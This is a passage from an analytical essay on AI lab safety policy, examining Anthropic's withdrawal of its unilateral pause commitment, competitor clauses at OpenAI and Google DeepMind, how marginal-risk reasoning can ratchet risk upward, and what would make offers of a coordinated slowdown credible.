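| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
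| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for AI-accelerated research |

Not every change weakened the policy, and Anthropic gave reasons for the ones that did. For example, it excluded insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover because its main worry at that level was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and theft by a few employees would hardly affect that risk. But the company had been loosening its requirements for more than a year before it dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current in mid-November 2026.

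### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models, and that promising alone to stop made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

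Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the change. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He wanted them to push companies to work harder on safeguards and give regulators something to build on. He says the old policy made Claude much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because Anthropic had to coordinate many teams to meet a standard it had announced.

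The higher levels worked less well. Staff understood them to require protection against thieves backed by a foreign state, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. GovAI notes that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, even if it had.

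Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire. He thought some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that a leader is in the best position to propose a mutual pause. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, which he describes in a private document, but he was not confident that he could define them well enough for a promise. Because outsiders can't read the document, it gives them no reason to raise their estimate of s.

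Some people felt Anthropic had broken its word. One critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so he could resist the Sirens. Others said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

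GovAI's first reaction was negative, but it became more favourable on a closer reading. It thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the competitor clause, or drop it openly. GovAI preferred the last, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. But it also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals or get the board's approval before releasing very capable models. GovAI also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had been.

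If Anthropic was not going to pause, it was better to admit it, just as Professor Procrastinate should tell the editor if he won't write the review. But the admission weakens the case for having entered the race. In the illustration above, if outsiders lower their estimate of s from 60% to 30%, the estimated risk from entering rises from 18% to 21%, and the decision to enter, which had seemed right, now seems to have made things worse. People who supported Anthropic in 2023 because they expected it to stop at a danger point now have less reason to support it.

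### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with a two-column table. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other lists recommendations for every frontier developer, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans at the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state couldn't cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the developer's models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all important AI development and have AI search the logs for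 trouble, test Claude's alignment systematically, and publish its findings for outside review. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop if the results are bad.

Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations, and it makes a third, weaker promise, in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The wording below follows that policy. A "highly capable" model is one that reaches the research threshold.

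| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
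| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The two promises to delay apply when a lab is alone in front or when all its rivals are careful. Neither covers a close race with at least one rival that can't show its models are safe, which is the race Anthropic is in. OpenAI is close behind, and its chief scientist has written that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

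GovAI describes the change in Anthropic's policy as a change in starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax, while under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules could lead to the same safeguards. But Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and in those cases the safeguards stay at their starting level.

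### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The research threshold was soon tested. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, and progress must seem likely to keep accelerating. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year brings two years' gains, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

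*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

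Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. In the filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. Its policy commits it to the security, logging and testing plans described above, but not to a pause.

The old policy, version 2.2, would probably have led to a different result. It required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing any model that could cause this sort of acceleration. If Karnofsky was right that Anthropic couldn't achieve this quickly without pausing, the company would have had to pause or use its competitor clause. But the old threshold concerned what one model could do, while the new one also covers the pace of progress across models, so perhaps no single model had triggered the old requirement yet.

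Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by six weeks, until its safeguards are ready. This is close to what the old policy would have demanded, but on a small scale. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But Anthropic decided for itself how long to wait and what will count as ready.

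### Competitor clauses at other labs

Anthropic's policy had a narrow clause about competitors from the start, and other labs later added their own. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI attached more conditions in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than DeepMind's, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has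 met them.

OpenAI also has a much older promise, in its 2018 Charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A competitor clause, by contrast, lets a lab lower its safeguards when a rival makes progress.

If OpenAI kept this promise when a careful rival was ahead, one fewer company would be racing, and the rival would have OpenAI's help. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. Anthropic currently has the most capable public model and says it builds AI for the sake of safety, yet OpenAI continues to compete with it. OpenAI can say that neither company is close enough to AGI, or that it doesn't trust Anthropic's values. Amodei left OpenAI because he distrusted its leaders, so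 he can hardly expect them to accept Anthropic as the safe lab.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Competitor clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a lab's model adds to what would exist without it. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second such model adds little danger. The idea is partly right, and a lab that ignored it would spend money on safeguards that add little protection.

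A problem arises when two labs use each other as the baseline. Suppose each lab runs a 2% risk of catastrophe and has a policy of accepting as much risk as the other. Neither can inspect the other, so each overestimates the other's risk by half, putting it at 3%.

1. Lab A thinks Lab B is running a 3% risk, so it relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 3%.
2. Lab B now thinks Lab A is running a 4.5% risk, so it relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 4.5%.

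Neither lab wanted to be more dangerous than the other, but the risk at Lab B has more than doubled. A clause that allows a lab to relax its safeguards does not require it to tighten them, so guesses that are too low don't cancel out guesses that are too high. Mistaken guesses can therefore raise the risk but not lower it.

OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than its rival helps only if its risk estimates are accurate. Suppose two labs each start at 2% risk and aim to stay a tenth below what they believe the other's risk to be. If each overestimates the other's risk by half, both would rise to 2.7% and then to about 3.6%.

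Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. If the company relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve such a decision, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so it may not be able to stop a determined company.

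A fixed limit on risk would stop labs from accepting more and more of it, because no lab could use a rival's risk to justify its own. Anthropic replies that a limit binding only the careful lab may just take that lab out of the race. If three labs are racing and only one has promised to stop at a 5% risk, that lab will be the first to leave, and the other two will decide what happens next.

A lab's rivals may carry on if it stops, which is a serious objection to a promise to stop for good. But Gan's model suggests that one lab's restraint can lower the total risk even then. The objection is also weaker against smaller promises. A lab could promise to wait up to three months whenever it missed its own standard, and to tell the government and the public why. It would probably fall behind somewhat but stay near the frontier. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading lab can manage a delay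 of this kind, and the company could have promised it in advance.

### Offers to slow down together

A lab that would lose too much by stopping alone can offer to slow down if others do. The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" was a partial step towards such an offer. As quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it asked governments to support international work on the tools for a slowdown, which is less than asking for a slowdown. The project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed, in a given country or worldwide. It suggests that domestic regulation could sensibly come first.

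The petition shows that many people inside the labs would welcome a common limit, but the employees who signed it could not commit their companies. If OpenAI slowed down in response, the petition would not oblige Anthropic to do the same.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to this one alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei was not calling for anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

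The real offer to slow down is in the second step, which Anthropic can't carry out alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic treats everything beyond the evaluators as something the whole industry must do. He also reads the business plan as reaching recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Telling investors this gives rivals a reason to doubt that Anthropic would slow down much if negotiations dragged on, even if it sincerely wants a common limit.

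An agreement between labs to release stronger models later could also look like an antitrust violation, because governments usually prohibit competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered companies advice on the problem. The labs' failure to sign a pact is therefore easier to excuse than their failure to ask Washington to permit one.

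Amodei's rivals endorsed the plan, but Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, not on speed. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a Cold War playbook.

The White House accord at the end of September dealt only with the easier part of Amodei's plan. Its controls, audits and board oversight could help enforce a limit on the pace of research, but the accord doesn't set one, so a company could keep every promise in it and still double its pace. If Anthropic is waiting for a common limit before it slows down further, the accord brings that limit closer only by getting companies used to outside checks.

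### Amodei's proposal for a law

In his November essay, Amodei changed the offer from an agreement between companies to a law. The outline's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block a model's training or use inside the company, as well as its release. That would close a gap in many safety rules, because a lab can use a dangerous model for research without selling it.

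For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The company therefore thinks a wait four to six times as long might be reasonable if everyone had to observe it, which shows how much its caution depends on its rivals.

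That gap isn't hypocrisy, just as it isn't hypocritical to want higher taxes on everyone without volunteering to pay extra while others pay nothing, and Anthropic has at least given something up. But outsiders can learn from the 14-day wait only how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept, not what it thinks is safe.

Some lawmakers think even the longer wait is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's outline would let labs keep building stronger models as long as safety kept up, which is a good rule only if someone can tell whether safety is keeping up.

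### What would make an offer credible

Any lab can say that it would slow down if others did, even if it never intends to slow down. It doesn't have to do anything unless the others slow down. For rivals to rely on the offer, it needs a trigger that both sides can recognise, some way to verify compliance, and consequences for backing out.

The earlier payoffs for two labs show how these fit together. Suppose both labs agree to slow down for a year, and each earns the amounts in the table every month. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 × 12 = 36. If Lab B secretly races for d months before Lab A finds out and races too, Lab B gets

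4d + 1 × (12 − d) = 12 + 3d

Lab B does better by cheating only if cheating brings it more than 36, so it should keep its word if Lab A would catch it within eight months. If detection takes ten months, cheating brings 42, and the agreement will hold only if the penalty for cheating is more than 6.

A head start may be worth much more than 4 a month when AI is speeding up AI research. If racing alone is worth 9 a month, a lab that cheats comes out ahead after only three months. If a short lead could bring lasting dominance, perhaps no later penalty would be large enough, and the agreement would depend on catching a violation almost at once. Evaluators working inside a lab might catch a large training run that quickly, but probably not a clever idea that makes training more efficient.

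A promise to slow down when AI doubles the pace of research leaves a lot of room for dispute if one estimate of the speedup is 1.97 times and another is 2. It would be easier to check a promise not to begin a training run above a stated size before a stated date. But labs could find ways to train more capable models with smaller runs, so even that rule would need regular revision.

| Offer or promise | What triggers it | Who checks | Cost of backing out |
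|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promises to delay | A clear lead, or proof that all close rivals are safe | Mostly Anthropic | Reputation |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI | Reputation |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Nobody | None for the companies |
| Second step of Amodei's plan | An agreement among democratic labs | Embedded evaluators | Still to be agreed |
| White House accord | None that limits speed | Outside auditors | Reputation |
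| Amodei's proposed law | Legal thresholds, if Congress passes them | Government or licensed testers | Regulators can block training or release |

Only the last would make a lab slow down against its will, and Congress hasn't passed it. Anthropic, by contrast, began to slow down without waiting for anyone to accept an offer. Acting is more convincing than promising, but rivals need to know that the delay is real. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone at the company would probably expose a fake delay.

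Anthropic could make a much stronger offer without a new law, as long as regulators confirmed that the offer didn't break competition rules. It could promise to wait 60 days before using its next model for AI research if OpenAI and Google made the same promise by a given date. METR could confirm the start and end of each wait, and each company could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke its word. If OpenAI and Google refused, the public would know, and Anthropic would have better evidence for its claim that competition leaves it no choice.
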